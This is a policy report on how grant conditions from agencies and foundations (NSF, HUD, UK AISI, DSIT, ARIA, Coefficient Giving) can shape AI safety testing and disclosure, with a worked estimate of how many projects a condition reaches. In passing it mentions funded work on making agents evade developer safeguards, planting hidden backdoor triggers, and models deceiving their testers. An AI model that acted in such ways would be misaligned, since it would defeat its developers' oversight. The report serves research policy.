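# Research grant conditions as a way to shape disclosure and safety practice in AI

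## How a research grant binds the people who take it

A research grant is money that a public agency or private foundation gives to an institution, usually a university, so that its researchers can carry out a project. Nearly every grant comes with conditions, which the recipient must meet to receive or keep the money. These range from rules about travel receipts to bans on publishing a result. Some funders of artificial intelligence (AI) research want their conditions to change what researchers publish, what they test, and what they report when something goes wrong. Hardly anyone has measured whether this works for AI. Most of the evidence comes from biomedicine and research on dangerous pathogens, where funders have tried it for longer.

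### The housing department's cameras

An American public housing program is a good example of how grant conditions work, although it doesn't fund research. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gives local housing authorities about $10 million a year in security grants, capped at $250,000 per authority. HUD's *Emergency Safety and Security Grants Annual Funding Notification and Application Process* (2022) lists cameras among the things the money could buy. Its list of prohibited purchases includes patrol cars, guards' salaries and any security equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but not facial recognition.

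In *Eyes on the poor*, MacMillan (2023) of the *Washington Post* asked the recipients what they had bought and found 41 housing authorities that had bought cameras with recent grants, nearly all from fiscal years 2021 and 2022. The grant terms did not forbid facial recognition. Eleven of the authorities had systems with it, and six of those planned to use it. In Scott County, Virginia, officials put up 80 cameras and loaded the system with photographs of everyone they had barred from the property. In Steubenville, Ohio, the authority threatened to evict a woman with vision loss after its cameras caught her lending her key fob to an unauthorised guest, a friend who was bringing her groceries. A HUD spokeswoman said the department had never meant the grants to help punish tenants for breaking their leases, but that doing so "is not a violation of the grant terms."

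As a remedy, HUD's *Emergency Safety and Security Grants Annual Funding Notification and Application Process* (2023), issued on 21 April 2023, added one line, "Automated surveillance and facial recognition technology", to the list of things recipients cannot buy with the money. The line bound only future recipients, so authorities that already owned the cameras could keep using them.

The ban was also loosely drafted. HUD defined neither of its two terms, and in the same notice it added licence plate readers to the list of eligible purchases, although these seem to be automated surveillance in the ordinary sense. The ban applied to only one programme. HUD confirmed a year later, in its *Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024), that authorities could still buy surveillance equipment with its other grants, so an authority that wanted facial recognition could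 pay for it from one of those.

Research funders face both of these problems on a larger scale. A condition's reach is the share of the relevant research it applies to. Displacement is the movement of research to funders, firms or countries without the condition.

HUD could only ask housing authorities to limit their use of cameras that were already installed. In September 2023 a senior official, Monocchio (2023), wrote to the authorities' directors that surveillance should be used only to identify threats to residents' safety. In 2025 the congressional watchdog GAO still found HUD's guidance too general on privacy risks and on sharing data with the police.

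Bateyko and Levy (2025), who surveyed US grant notices for terms on AI in *One Bad NOFO?*, conclude from the HUD camera case that a grantmaking agency's key power is its ability to plan ahead. That seems right, though planning ahead is harder for research than for cameras. HUD could have learned what the cameras did from the product brochure, whereas a funder of AI research has to write terms for results that nobody has yet.

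### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

How far a funder can direct the work after signing depends partly on the legal instrument. The three main ones in US law are grants, cooperative agreements and procurement contracts. A grant transfers something of value for a public purpose, and the agency takes no substantial part in the work, according to the federal definition that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gives its grant staff. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose, but the definition in the Service's *Cooperative Agreement* provides for "substantial involvement" by the agency. In practice, according to Bateyko and Levy, this can mean that agency staff help develop the solution, give technical assistance or oversee activities while the award runs. Under a procurement contract, the agency buys goods or services for its own use, so it can specify what it wants and refuse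 what falls short.

When a US agency procures an AI system for a high-impact use, such as shaping decisions about medical care or policing, current White House policy requires an impact assessment, testing before deployment and continued monitoring. Bateyko and Levy point out that this policy does not apply to grant programmes. A university could build a similar system with grant money without having to take any of these steps, unless the agency had written them into the grant.

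A funder cannot choose a contract just because it offers the most control. According to a Defense Department rule that CustomsMobile reproduces, the governing statute ties the choice to the nature of the relationship between agency and recipient. The distinction is not sharp, however, and agencies have complained that research and development fits neither grants nor contracts neatly. For safety work, the cooperative agreement looks underused. A funder may want to decide with the researchers, midway through a project, whether a worrying test result is a reason to pause, and an ordinary grant gives it no role in that decision.

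### Who signs and who does the work

Universities, rather than individual researchers, usually accept research grants. For example, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, offered $20 million over two years for AI safety research through a public call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The call sought research on machine-learning systems whose safety the researchers could back with rigorous evidence. Universities apply on behalf of their faculty. An official authorized to sign for the university submits the application, and NSF sends the award to the university.

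The principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project, designs the experiments, supervises the students and writes the reports. But it is the university that has agreed to NSF's conditions, so it must get its own employee to follow them. Universities have offices that do this for accounting rules. A rule about when to stop training a model is harder to enforce, because only the people in the lab can tell when that moment has come, and they may never have read the award terms, the binding text that the university accepted with the money. An unpaid collaborator at a company has even less connection to those terms. NSF asks applicants to list such collaborators, but they receive none of the money and sign nothing.

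### From the call to the next application

A funder has the most freedom to set conditions in the call for proposals, when nobody yet has a claim on the money. It can say what it will pay for, who may apply and what a proposal must contain. NSF ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. It required four labelled sections (components, rationale, safety plan and validation) and returned without review any proposal that lacked one. Applicants for the larger awards, between $800,001 and $1.5 million, also had to plan experiments on an actual learning-enabled system or have their proposals returned without review. Rules like these take almost no effort to enforce, since a programme officer can check them by looking at the proposal, but they don't separate good safety plans from bad ones.

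Selection criteria determine how much a requirement counts when proposals are judged. NSF usually sends a proposal to between three and ten outside experts, who judge it on intellectual merit and broader impacts. For this call, NSF also told them to judge the four safety sections. Leaving a requirement out of the criteria can weaken it badly. Bateyko and Levy describe a programme in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology paid for laser-made maps of building interiors. In the programme description, the agency said applicants should explain how they would use the lasers safely and notify the people in the building. But the review criteria mentioned only a clear understanding of the programme's goals, so applicants had to guess whether laser safety would count in their favour.

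For a short time between choosing a project and signing the grant, a funder still holds all the money. It can use this time to demand a finished risk assessment or an approval from the university's own committee. At NSF, a separate office reviews the business, financial and policy side during this time, and only its officers can commit the agency. US agencies can also set special conditions for recipients with a poor record of compliance.

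An NSF award consists of the award notice, the budget, the general conditions, any announcement that the notice incorporates, and the proposal itself. Because the proposal is part of the award, a safety test that a researcher promised in order to win the competition becomes part of what the university has agreed to, even if the funder writes no separate condition requiring it.

Once work has begun, the funder's leverage depends on how much money it has yet to pay. If it pays in stages, it can make each payment conditional on a report, a completed test or a deposit of data. NSF requires an annual report at least 90 days before the end of each budget period, covering accomplishments, participants, publications and other products, and a late report delays any future instalment. In the safety programme, though, NSF planned to make standard grants, which commit the whole sum at the outset, so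 there was little funding left to delay. The annual report is also the researcher's own account. By submitting it, the principal investigator certifies that it is accurate and complete, which gives some assurance, but a funder that wants to hear about a failed safety test should ask for that specifically.

At close-out, when the grant ends, the funder can ask for whatever the project has produced. NSF requires a final report and a plain summary for the public within 120 days, and it posts the summary exactly as the researcher wrote it. By then the money has gone, so the remaining pressure comes from the prospect of future grants. If a project's reports are missing, NSF holds up pending proposals from every lead researcher on it. HUD goes further in its notices and refuses applicants with certain unresolved civil rights findings against them, even if the findings are unrelated to an earlier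 grant. Such rules put strong pressure on a laboratory that depends on one grant after another, but very little on a researcher who is about to leave for a company.

Bateyko and Levy note that agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun. Because an award is an agreement, a new duty generally needs the university's consent, and a university that has already hired staff for the project has little reason to agree to more work. Enforcement powers don't solve this problem. HUD can give a housing authority that misuses its money between 30 and 120 days to correct the misuse, and can then impose sanctions, but only if the authority has breached its terms, which it did not do by buying the cameras.

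A funder that wants one more safety test can wait and ask for it at the next instalment or renewal. It may also be able to end the grant, but that is a clumsy way to get one test. US agencies already have some power to end grants when their priorities change. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes a proposed government-wide rule that would widen this power. Congress has blocked the rule until 11 December 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026).

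### Four kinds of term

The grant terms that affect safety and disclosure fall into four kinds. Bateyko and Levy found real AI examples of three, all from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. The example of the fourth kind, a limit on disclosure, is hypothetical.

- Pre-award review is an assessment of a project's risks that someone must finish before the funder releases money. In January 2025 the institute required applicants who wanted to study AI in the criminal justice system to identify the safety and rights risks of the AI they would use.
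- Testing and reporting duties oblige researchers to examine what they build and to tell the funder what they find. In 2018 the institute required developers of AI tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes at the end of the award, so that a third party could audit them.
- A sharing mandate requires the recipient to make data, code, papers or results available. In some research programmes that favour machine-learning methods, the institute requires grantees to share the datasets they generate, though with the institute and not necessarily with the public.
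- A disclosure limit delays, narrows or forbids publication or release. A funder might require a team that trains a model on virology data to keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, private until a biosecurity reviewer has cleared them.

A sharing mandate can conflict with a disclosure limit, most sharply in dual-use research, whose results could readily cause serious harm as well as good. Grant conditions also take effect at different times. A pre-award review happens before anyone knows what the project will find, while a disclosure limit may have no effect for three years and then matter a great deal in one week. Both still have to be in the grant papers when the university signs.

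### Foundations

A private foundation works through much the same stages under looser rules. It needs no statute to authorise a programme, and the federal rules for grants do not govern its own money. It can fund a researcher without publishing a call. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months of the deadline, and warns that large or complex proposals may take longer. A foundation's staff and board largely set their own pace, and may decide within days.

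A foundation also has more discretion than an agency. It can negotiate a term with a single laboratory, try it for a year and drop it, while an agency that has published its criteria has to apply them to every applicant. This flexibility is an advantage in funding AI research because nobody yet knows which terms work.

Foundations are less accountable than federal agencies. Reporters and members of Congress could read HUD's notices and ask why they didn't mention facial recognition. NSF sends rejected applicants the reviews and an explanation. A foundation answers mainly to its board, its donors and charity law. It can keep its grant agreements private, and then outsiders may not know that a condition exists, let alone whether it changed anything.

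A foundation that gives its money through an agency gives up most of this freedom. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) helped pay for NSF's safety programme, but NSF ran the review and made every award decision. The funders could observe, read the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and receive the annual and final reports. Their employees could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

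## What AI funders ask for in 2026

Funders of AI research describe in detail what they want people to study, and they closely monitor how recipients spend the money. Few publicly require researchers to test a model for dangers, to stop when a test goes badly, or to keep a hazardous result private.

### Nine conditions in 407 American calls

To see how US agencies govern AI through grants, Bateyko and Levy collected the full text of calls from Grants.gov, the federal clearing house. They excluded the defence and intelligence agencies, which left 40,514 calls posted between 2009 and 2024. A search for 13 terms from White House AI policy, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", matched 633 of them. The researchers then read the matches and kept 407, discarding those in which AI was incidental, for example because the term appeared only in a boilerplate appendix.

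Most of these calls promote AI. Agencies offered to fund research on AI in 124 of them, training people to work with AI in 108, and building AI tools in 60. In another six, they encouraged recipients to work with industry. In the remaining 109, agencies suggested AI only as a means to another end. HUD, for example, proposed using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction.

Only nine of the 407 calls, about 2%, contained criteria or conditions specific to AI. In some of these, funders asked applicants for information. In 2024 the Department of Energy asked applicants to one programme to describe their AI methods and say who would be responsible for them. The Department of Health and Human Services asked applicants for health-data grants to show that they knew the federal principles for safe and responsible AI.

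Other agencies discouraged or banned AI. The Library of Congress forbade recipients to produce teaching materials with generative AI, including ChatGPT, though it allowed spellcheckers. The Environmental Protection Agency would not fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a water pollution programme, because it wanted explainable predictions. The State Department's human rights bureau used to warn applicants that AI projects were rarely competitive, and later told them not to focus on AI without a clear strategic use for human rights. The department also restricted AI projects in a programme on Eastern Europe, partly because it had no expert who could evaluate them.

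In 2018, the National Institute of Justice required grant recipients to hand over anti-trafficking prototypes that a third party could audit. This is the only condition Bateyko and Levy describe that put the AI itself under outside examination. An agency that holds the prototype can have someone else try to make it fail, rather than rely on a report that gives the developer's opinion of it. But the handover came at the end of the award, when the developers had little money left to fix whatever the auditor found.

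The White House has twice declined to set a general rule for grants. Its 2024 memo required agencies to manage the risks of the AI they use but expressly exempted grants, although advocacy groups had asked it to include them. The 2025 replacement also leaves them out. The administration that issued the 2024 memo did attach biosecurity risk controls to grant funding, under the same executive order that led to the memo.

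Bateyko and Levy acknowledge that many grants may need no AI condition because AI plays too small a part in the project. But 25 of the 407 calls were for work in areas such as policing, education and medicine, where White House policy could class the AI as high-impact if an agency were buying it. Calls rarely give enough detail to show whether a particular project would qualify.

The survey is a weaker guide to AI research itself. NSF and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, are missing from the data, probably because they publish calls on their own sites. The survey therefore doesn't include the NSF call that required a safety plan, and it doesn't include any calls from the defence agencies. The other agencies don't have to post their full calls on Grants.gov either. Bateyko and Levy also counted a rule only if the agency tied it to AI, so the nine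 exclude general duties to share data, even where those would cover a training set. Nine is best read as a minimum, and mainly for agencies that fund AI as a means to another goal.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds AI safety work, has run three grant schemes with noticeably different terms.

The first scheme paid up to £200,000 for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI. Under AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* FAQ, recipients own what they create, provided they make every reasonable effort to share their knowledge with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funder that helped run the competition, can agree in writing to an exception.

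This strong sharing mandate treats openness as the safe choice unless a researcher asks for an exception. That is reasonable for a study of how schools cope with chatbots, but less so for a tool that finds weak points in a power grid, and a researcher keen to publish may not think to ask. AISI chose 20 projects under the scheme, which is now closed to applicants.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. According to AISI's *Grants* page, the institute pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional circumstances. Recipients also attend regular progress meetings. Before the institute awards a grant, each shortlisted applicant spends about two weeks reworking the proposal with an AISI "Research Sponsor". This lets the institute influence an experiment's design without writing a grant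 condition, and probably with less friction. The binding terms are also public, since Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site, lists the fund's international grant agreement among the documents for applicants.

The largest grants came from the Alignment Project, an international coalition that funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. They covered all eligible costs and were normally between £50,000 and £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. Applications have closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* page says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published the standard agreement for the projects it funds itself. Other coalition members may use different terms.

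The agreement gives the department unusually tight control over the work. Every month, the recipient reports against agreed performance measures and the department reviews the grant. The department pays each instalment only once it is satisfied that the recipient has delivered and paid for that period's work. If a project stalls in its third month, the department still holds most of a six-month grant, whereas NSF would have had very little left to withhold in its safety programme.

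The department can also change the work after the grant is signed, which most American agencies find hard to do. It can alter the funded activities or the size of the grant on reasonable written notice, and it can redefine the performance measures or demand remedial work after a review. The recipient may not change the activities at all. If a project produced a worrying result in its second month, the department could add a safety test in the third without waiting for a renewal. The recipient's main protection is that either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice, but a university that has hired staff for the project would find it expensive to refuse a test this way.

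Despite this control, the standard terms require nothing specific to AI safety. They include no duty to test a model, no limit on releasing one, and no stop-and-report trigger, which is a defined result at which the researcher must pause and tell the funder. They do require the recipient to immediately notify the department of anything that threatens the project, including anything that could damage the reputation of the project or the department. A researcher who found that a model could help someone build a weapon would probably have to report it under this clause, but only because of the risk to reputation.

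The agreement also addresses openness only indirectly. The grant can cover the cost of publishing results, but the recipient has no duty to publish. The recipient owns the intellectual property and gives the department a worldwide licence to use, reproduce and publish the material in support of other projects. The department could therefore release code that a team preferred to keep private. The agreement has no equivalent of the earlier scheme's open-source rule.

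Much of this looks like general government paperwork that officials adapted for AI research. Nearly all of it would suit a grant in another field, such as one for a science festival, and the published copy still has a margin note in which a civil servant asks whether the default clauses need changing. The annex for performance measures is blank because the department and each recipient fill it in together. They could add a safety test there, which would bind the recipient, but outsiders cannot tell from the template whether any project has one.

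### ARIA, foundations and industry money

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and speculative research, steers its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme by dividing one large problem into parts. The programme aims to have AI agents model and verify critical systems. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the theory teams are to define formal languages in which people, and later AI systems, can describe the world, state a safety requirement and prove that a controller meets it. ARIA wants more than a dozen teams to produce a single dissertation-length definition of these languages. The agency has thus specified the finished product as well as the topic. It directs the content of the research, but not how the researchers handle hazards that arise.

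Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* sorts 21 research areas by preference. Eight have a star because the foundation was especially eager to fund them, and three have a dagger because applicants faced a higher bar. Applicants could begin with a 300-word expression of interest. The only condition on awards in the main text of the call is that recipients must pass legal due diligence before payment.

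Several of the starred areas involve producing bad behaviour on purpose. The foundation wanted new ways of getting AI agents to do what their developers had tried to prevent, and experiments in which researchers plant hidden triggers in a model to see whether safety training removes them. This work is valuable, and defences would be hard to test without it. But criminals can also use an effective new attack, and the call has no general rule on whether researchers should warn the developer before publishing one. The award agreement, which is not part of the call, may include such a rule.

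The AI Safety Fund raises a different concern. Its money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, has managed the fund directly since the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. One is studying whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and another is automating the search for biosecurity weaknesses in AI.

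An association of AI companies is paying outsiders to look for dangers in the kind of product its members sell. The announcement includes no award terms, so it is unclear whether a grantee can publish an unflattering result without the Forum's approval.

The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, makes more of its conditions public. Its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) requires recipients to submit two progress reports a year, comparing their results with the milestones they agreed at the start. Foresight usually pays small grants as a lump sum, which leaves it little to withhold, but may pay larger, multi-year projects in stages. Under its media policy, Foresight can publicise a project but asks for the recipient's consent and keeps confidential parts private.

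The selection criteria favor projects that reduce existential risk from AI, but none of them covers the risks a project might create. The criteria also favor "high-risk" projects, meaning projects that may well fail.

The Foresight Institute's newest condition concerns where grantees work. In its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, which closed on 31 October 2026, the institute strongly favoured applicants who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and it considered requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. The institute wants people to collaborate, but its staff will also learn far more about a project by working near it than they could from two reports a year.

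The table lists the terms in these programmes' public documents. A dash means that the funder's call or programme page does not specify the point, though the award agreement may.

| Programme | Milestones and payment | Reporting | Open outputs | Hazards arising from the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, DSIT agreement | Monthly instalments in arrears, tied to deliverables | Monthly, plus immediate notice of threats to the project or to reputations | Publishing is an eligible cost but not a duty | No specific term |
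| Challenge Fund, AISI | Monthly in arrears, after milestone reports | Progress updates and regular meetings | – | – |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, AISI | – | Regular meetings and contact with programme officers | Results to the public, software under an open-source licence | – |
| Safeguarded AI, ARIA | Specified outputs for each part of the programme | – | – | – |
| 2025 technical safety call, Open Philanthropy | Legal due diligence before payment | – | – | – |
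| AI Safety Fund, Frontier Model Forum | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 safety grants, Foresight Institute | Usually a lump sum, with stages for some larger projects | Twice a year | Only through topics, such as open-source research tools | No specific term |

The dashes are weak evidence about what funders require. The DSIT row is the most reliable, because the department has published a complete template. For Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund, the public documents are a funding call and a press announcement, and a lawyer would not put a duty to report a dangerous result in either.

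### Using AI and studying it

European funders have written more about AI than most, but their guidance is split between the effect that an AI system under study could have on other people and how scientists use AI tools in their own work.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, puts AI projects through an ethics review. In May 2026 the European Commission's research ethics team issued advice on assessing how such projects could affect people's fundamental rights. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, applicants should rate the risk to each right separately, from low to very high. Each rating depends on the probability and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the difficulty of undoing it. Applicants should not combine the ratings into a single number, because low risks to other rights could then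 hide a grave risk to one.

The note argues that researchers need this separate exercise because their existing data protection assessments tend to neglect other rights in practice. The advice is not legally binding. But under the note's checklist, ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one, and applicants who want funding are unlikely to refuse.

Among the funders' documents in this section, the note is the clearest attempt to make applicants think about the harm their own system could do. Its method suits a team building a tool to score loan applicants, because the team can work out whose rights are at stake. It is probably less useful for a team whose model becomes dangerous only when a stranger downloads it, since the team would have to guess who the stranger is and what he wants.

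The European Commission's better-known guidance, *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in its fourth edition, advises researchers, research organisations and funders on using generative AI in research. Its main principles are that researchers should consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, remain accountable for the results, protect confidential material and disclose their use of AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission presents them as applying existing expectations about research integrity to new tools.

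The October 2026 edition of the ERA Living Guidelines on generative AI in research is the most extensive revision since the guidelines first came out in 2024, and follows a smaller technical update in May 2026. The main additions are guidance on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and more detail on using AI to review papers and funding proposals, according to the European Commission's *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research updated* (2026). The 2024 edition's main message for funders was to help applicants use generative AI transparently, according to the summary in BayFOR's *Guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*.

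None of this replaces conditions on the AI under study. A team could follow these recommendations while training a model that helps people design pathogens. It would have to disclose that a chatbot had polished the paper, but the guidelines' main principles would not require it to test the model. The American conditions have the same gap. The Library of Congress's ban on ChatGPT in lesson materials protects the quality of the work it pays for but does not address whether ChatGPT is safe. A count of "AI conditions" in grants will overstate how much funders do about safety unless it separates rules on using AI tools from rules on the AI being studied.

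Research integrity and AI safety are becoming harder to separate. In its 2026 call, Foresight gives priority to projects in which AI is the main engine of the work, in fields that include automated nanotechnology and frontier biology. If an AI agent chooses the experiments, questions about how a scientist uses AI also concern what that agent might do. Guidance on supervising agents began as a matter of research integrity, but it could become a safety rule for such projects if funders made it binding.

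### Topics do most of the steering

Judging by the public evidence, AI funders steer research mostly by choosing topics. Coefficient Giving ranked 21 research areas and attached one condition to its awards. ARIA specified the entire intellectual product it wanted. AISI has realigned the Challenge Fund's priority areas with its own research agenda, so applicants can see what the institute wants before they apply. Across the US government, Bateyko and Levy found 407 calls that promoted or paid for AI work and only nine that put conditions on it.

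Funders set many conditions, mostly about money and delivery. Milestones enforce the choice of topic by holding a team to what it promised to study, and DSIT enforces this very firmly through monthly reviews.

Choosing which topics to fund has two advantages over attaching conditions to grants. It needs little enforcement, because people who apply to study, for example, how AI models deceive their testers generally want to do that work. It can also lead to research that nobody would otherwise have done, whereas a condition can only change research that is already going ahead.

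But a topic does not include instructions for what researchers should do if they find something dangerous. Safety funders may be relying on the judgement of the people they select, and they are probably mostly right to. Still, research that looks for new attacks or measures how well AI agents perform harmful tasks is among the AI research most likely to produce a hazardous result. A funder that already pays by milestone could address part of this problem with little extra work by making a safety test one of the milestones.

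## Estimating how much AI research a condition reaches

If a funder required a safety test as a condition of its grants, the condition would bind only grant recipients. Its effect would depend on how much research it covered, how many researchers avoided or ignored it, and how many would have run the test anyway.

### Who does AI research and who pays

Companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities made one, companies and universities made five together, and other organisations made two. The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list, choosing models for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so it doesn't cover every model. Even if grants had supported all eight models that companies did not make alone, a grant condition would have reached only about 8% of the list.

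Research papers show the opposite pattern. Universities produced 68.1% of AI papers in 2024 and companies 11.5%, excluding papers whose authors had no known affiliation. In the United States, companies' share was about a quarter. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 for 2024. They may be doing less research of this kind, but it seems more likely that they are publishing less of it.

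A grant condition on what researchers publish could apply to much of the AI literature, although universities pay for some papers themselves. Nearly all of the most powerful models would fall outside a condition on how developers test them.

The gap in spending is also large. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot. The Financial Times took its figures for the company from audited accounts, according to Asianet Newsable. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 university projects in its AI safety programme, which is about what OpenAI spent on research and development every five hours in 2025.

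Private safety funders give far more than NSF's programme did. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The foundation is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. OpenAI's research budget in 2025 was still about 55 times Coefficient's commitments that year.

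The comparison makes funders look weaker than they are. Of OpenAI's research spending, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, probably mostly for computing, and only part of the rest can have gone to safety. A grant to study how a model represents lies competes with a company's small team working on the same subject, not with its data centres. But some safety research needs the largest models, and grants cannot pay for the infrastructure behind them. Five tech companies may spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

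### Where funders have weight

Funders have the most influence over safety research outside companies. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the public grantmaking platform Manifund, estimates what 13 funders will give in 2026. The estimates total about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. Many of the estimates are best guesses, and the total counts some money twice because one funder gives to another.

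Much of this money supports whole organisations. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A condition on such a grant can cover most of the recipient's work, whereas a condition on a grant for one professor's project covers only that project.

But a safety lab often has several funders. FAR.AI, a non-profit lab, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and its main supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If one funder imposed a burdensome condition, such a lab could rely more on the others. The condition would be harder to avoid if several funders agreed to impose it.

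Government agencies have influence over research in subjects that companies neglect. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a joint programme with NSF for national security problems that lack immediate commercial uses. NSF's *AI Forge* page lists its subjects as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and resistance to attack. The programme's second call offers US universities about $1.5 million each for one year, according to Manifund. A team that wants to do this work has fewer possible funders than a team building a better coding assistant.

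Grant conditions are also promising in biological AI, because it depends heavily on public data. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that public funders have supported for decades. A company that never applies for a grant may still need data like this, so a condition on how grantees collect or release hazardous biological data could affect models that no grant paid for. University teams can also afford to train some specialised biological models, so funders can likely reach more of the developers.

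The operator of a publicly funded supercomputer can also attach terms to its use, and these apply no matter who pays the researchers' salaries. The terms matter less if researchers can get free computing elsewhere. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing it valued at $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund.

### From reach to changed projects

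A condition changes fewer projects than it reaches. In a hypothetical case, 100 projects should run a certain safety test, and 30 of them have grants that require it. Researchers on 10% of those 30 find other funding to avoid the requirement, which leaves 27. About 22 of these (80%) comply, but half of those would have run the test anyway. The condition has therefore changed testing in about 11 of the 30 projects it formally applied to.

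The calculation is a simple product:

*projects changed = projects covered × share that stay × share that comply × share of compliers who would not have acted anyway*

All of these numbers are invented, including the compliance rate, which in practice varies and is hard to measure. Multiplying them still helps a funder see which assumptions matter most. If 30% of the projects left instead of 10%, the condition would change about eight. If 90% of the compliers would have run the test anyway, it would change only about two.

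This last number is a particular problem for safety funders because the people they support are probably among the most likely to test their models without being told to. If nearly every safety lab already runs a test, requiring it would have almost no effect despite high compliance. The same requirement in a general machine-learning programme might meet more resistance and change much more. Before writing a condition, a funder could run a short survey of a sample of its current grantees to find out what they already do.

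A funder can also raise the first number in the product by applying the condition to every relevant project at any institution it funds. If that brings in 60 of the 100 projects and the other rates stay the same, the condition changes about 22 of them.

| | Funded projects only | Every project at a funded institution |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | 30 | 60 |
| Still covered after 10% leave | 27 | 54 |
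| Comply, at 80% | 21.6 | 43.2 |
| Would not have acted anyway, at half | 10.8 | 21.6 |

The other rates would probably change. A researcher whose work the funder does not support has less reason to cooperate, and the funder may not know that the project exists. Leaving is harder, though, because the researcher would have to change employers or persuade the university to give up the grant. Compliance would have to fall from 80% to 40% before the wider condition changed as few projects as the narrower one.

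Both versions treat every project as equally important. If the three projects that left in the first version were the most dangerous of the 30, the condition could have made things worse overall, because nobody would then be asking them for a test. Neither version would have much effect on the leading models. If the same rates applied to the eight notable models that companies did not make alone, and all eight had grants, a condition would have changed about three of the 95.

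### Terms that cover a whole institution

American research funders have used both voluntary and compulsory conditions that reach beyond the research they fund. The voluntary version comes from the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in studies that participating federal agencies conduct or support. A university that receives this support assures the government in writing that it will follow the rule. For years, the university could also tick a box on the assurance form to extend that promise to studies without federal money.

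Many universities ticked the box, and many of them later withdrew. After withdrawing, they no longer had to answer to federal regulators for a problem in an unfunded survey, and they could simplify the review of low-risk studies. When the government revised the rules in 2017, it said it would drop the option from the form.

The universities generally continued to review unfunded research under their own policies, so the withdrawals reduced what the government could enforce much more than they reduced ethical review. Universities may keep up a practice once they have committees and staff to run it, but an AI funder that relies on a voluntary promise should expect some universities to withdraw it.

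The National Institutes of Health (NIH) made wider coverage compulsory for genetic engineering. Its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together in the laboratory, date from 1976. They require institutions to register a biosafety committee with the agency to review experiments. According to a summary by NIH (2026), the guidelines are a condition of award that applies to NIH-supported institutions doing this kind of research. An institution cannot avoid them by funding an individual experiment from another source.

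In August 2026, NIH proposed a replacement that would extend the rules beyond engineered genetic material to biomedical laboratory research with natural disease agents, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease), wherever there is a known or potential risk to human health (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft would apply to research at any institution that receives any NIH funding, "irrespective of the source of funding". Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

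The draft would also apply to awards already active on that date. Agencies can rarely add a duty to a grant halfway through, so this is an unusually strong use of award terms. NIH can attempt it partly because a medical school could hardly give up all its NIH money to avoid the policy.

NIH would ease the burden of the wider coverage by reducing the work for lower-risk experiments. The full committee must now handle every review, but under the draft, one member or a small group could approve certain classes of research, such as work with well-characterised cell lines. The draft also excludes genetically modified plants. But a senior official at each institution would have to sign an assurance that the institution will comply. The assurance would need NIH's approval and would last four years.

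Conditions with wider coverage are becoming more common in the life sciences. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which concerns dangerous pathogen experiments, will require institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding to monitor some research that the government does not fund, according to the law firm Butler Snow.

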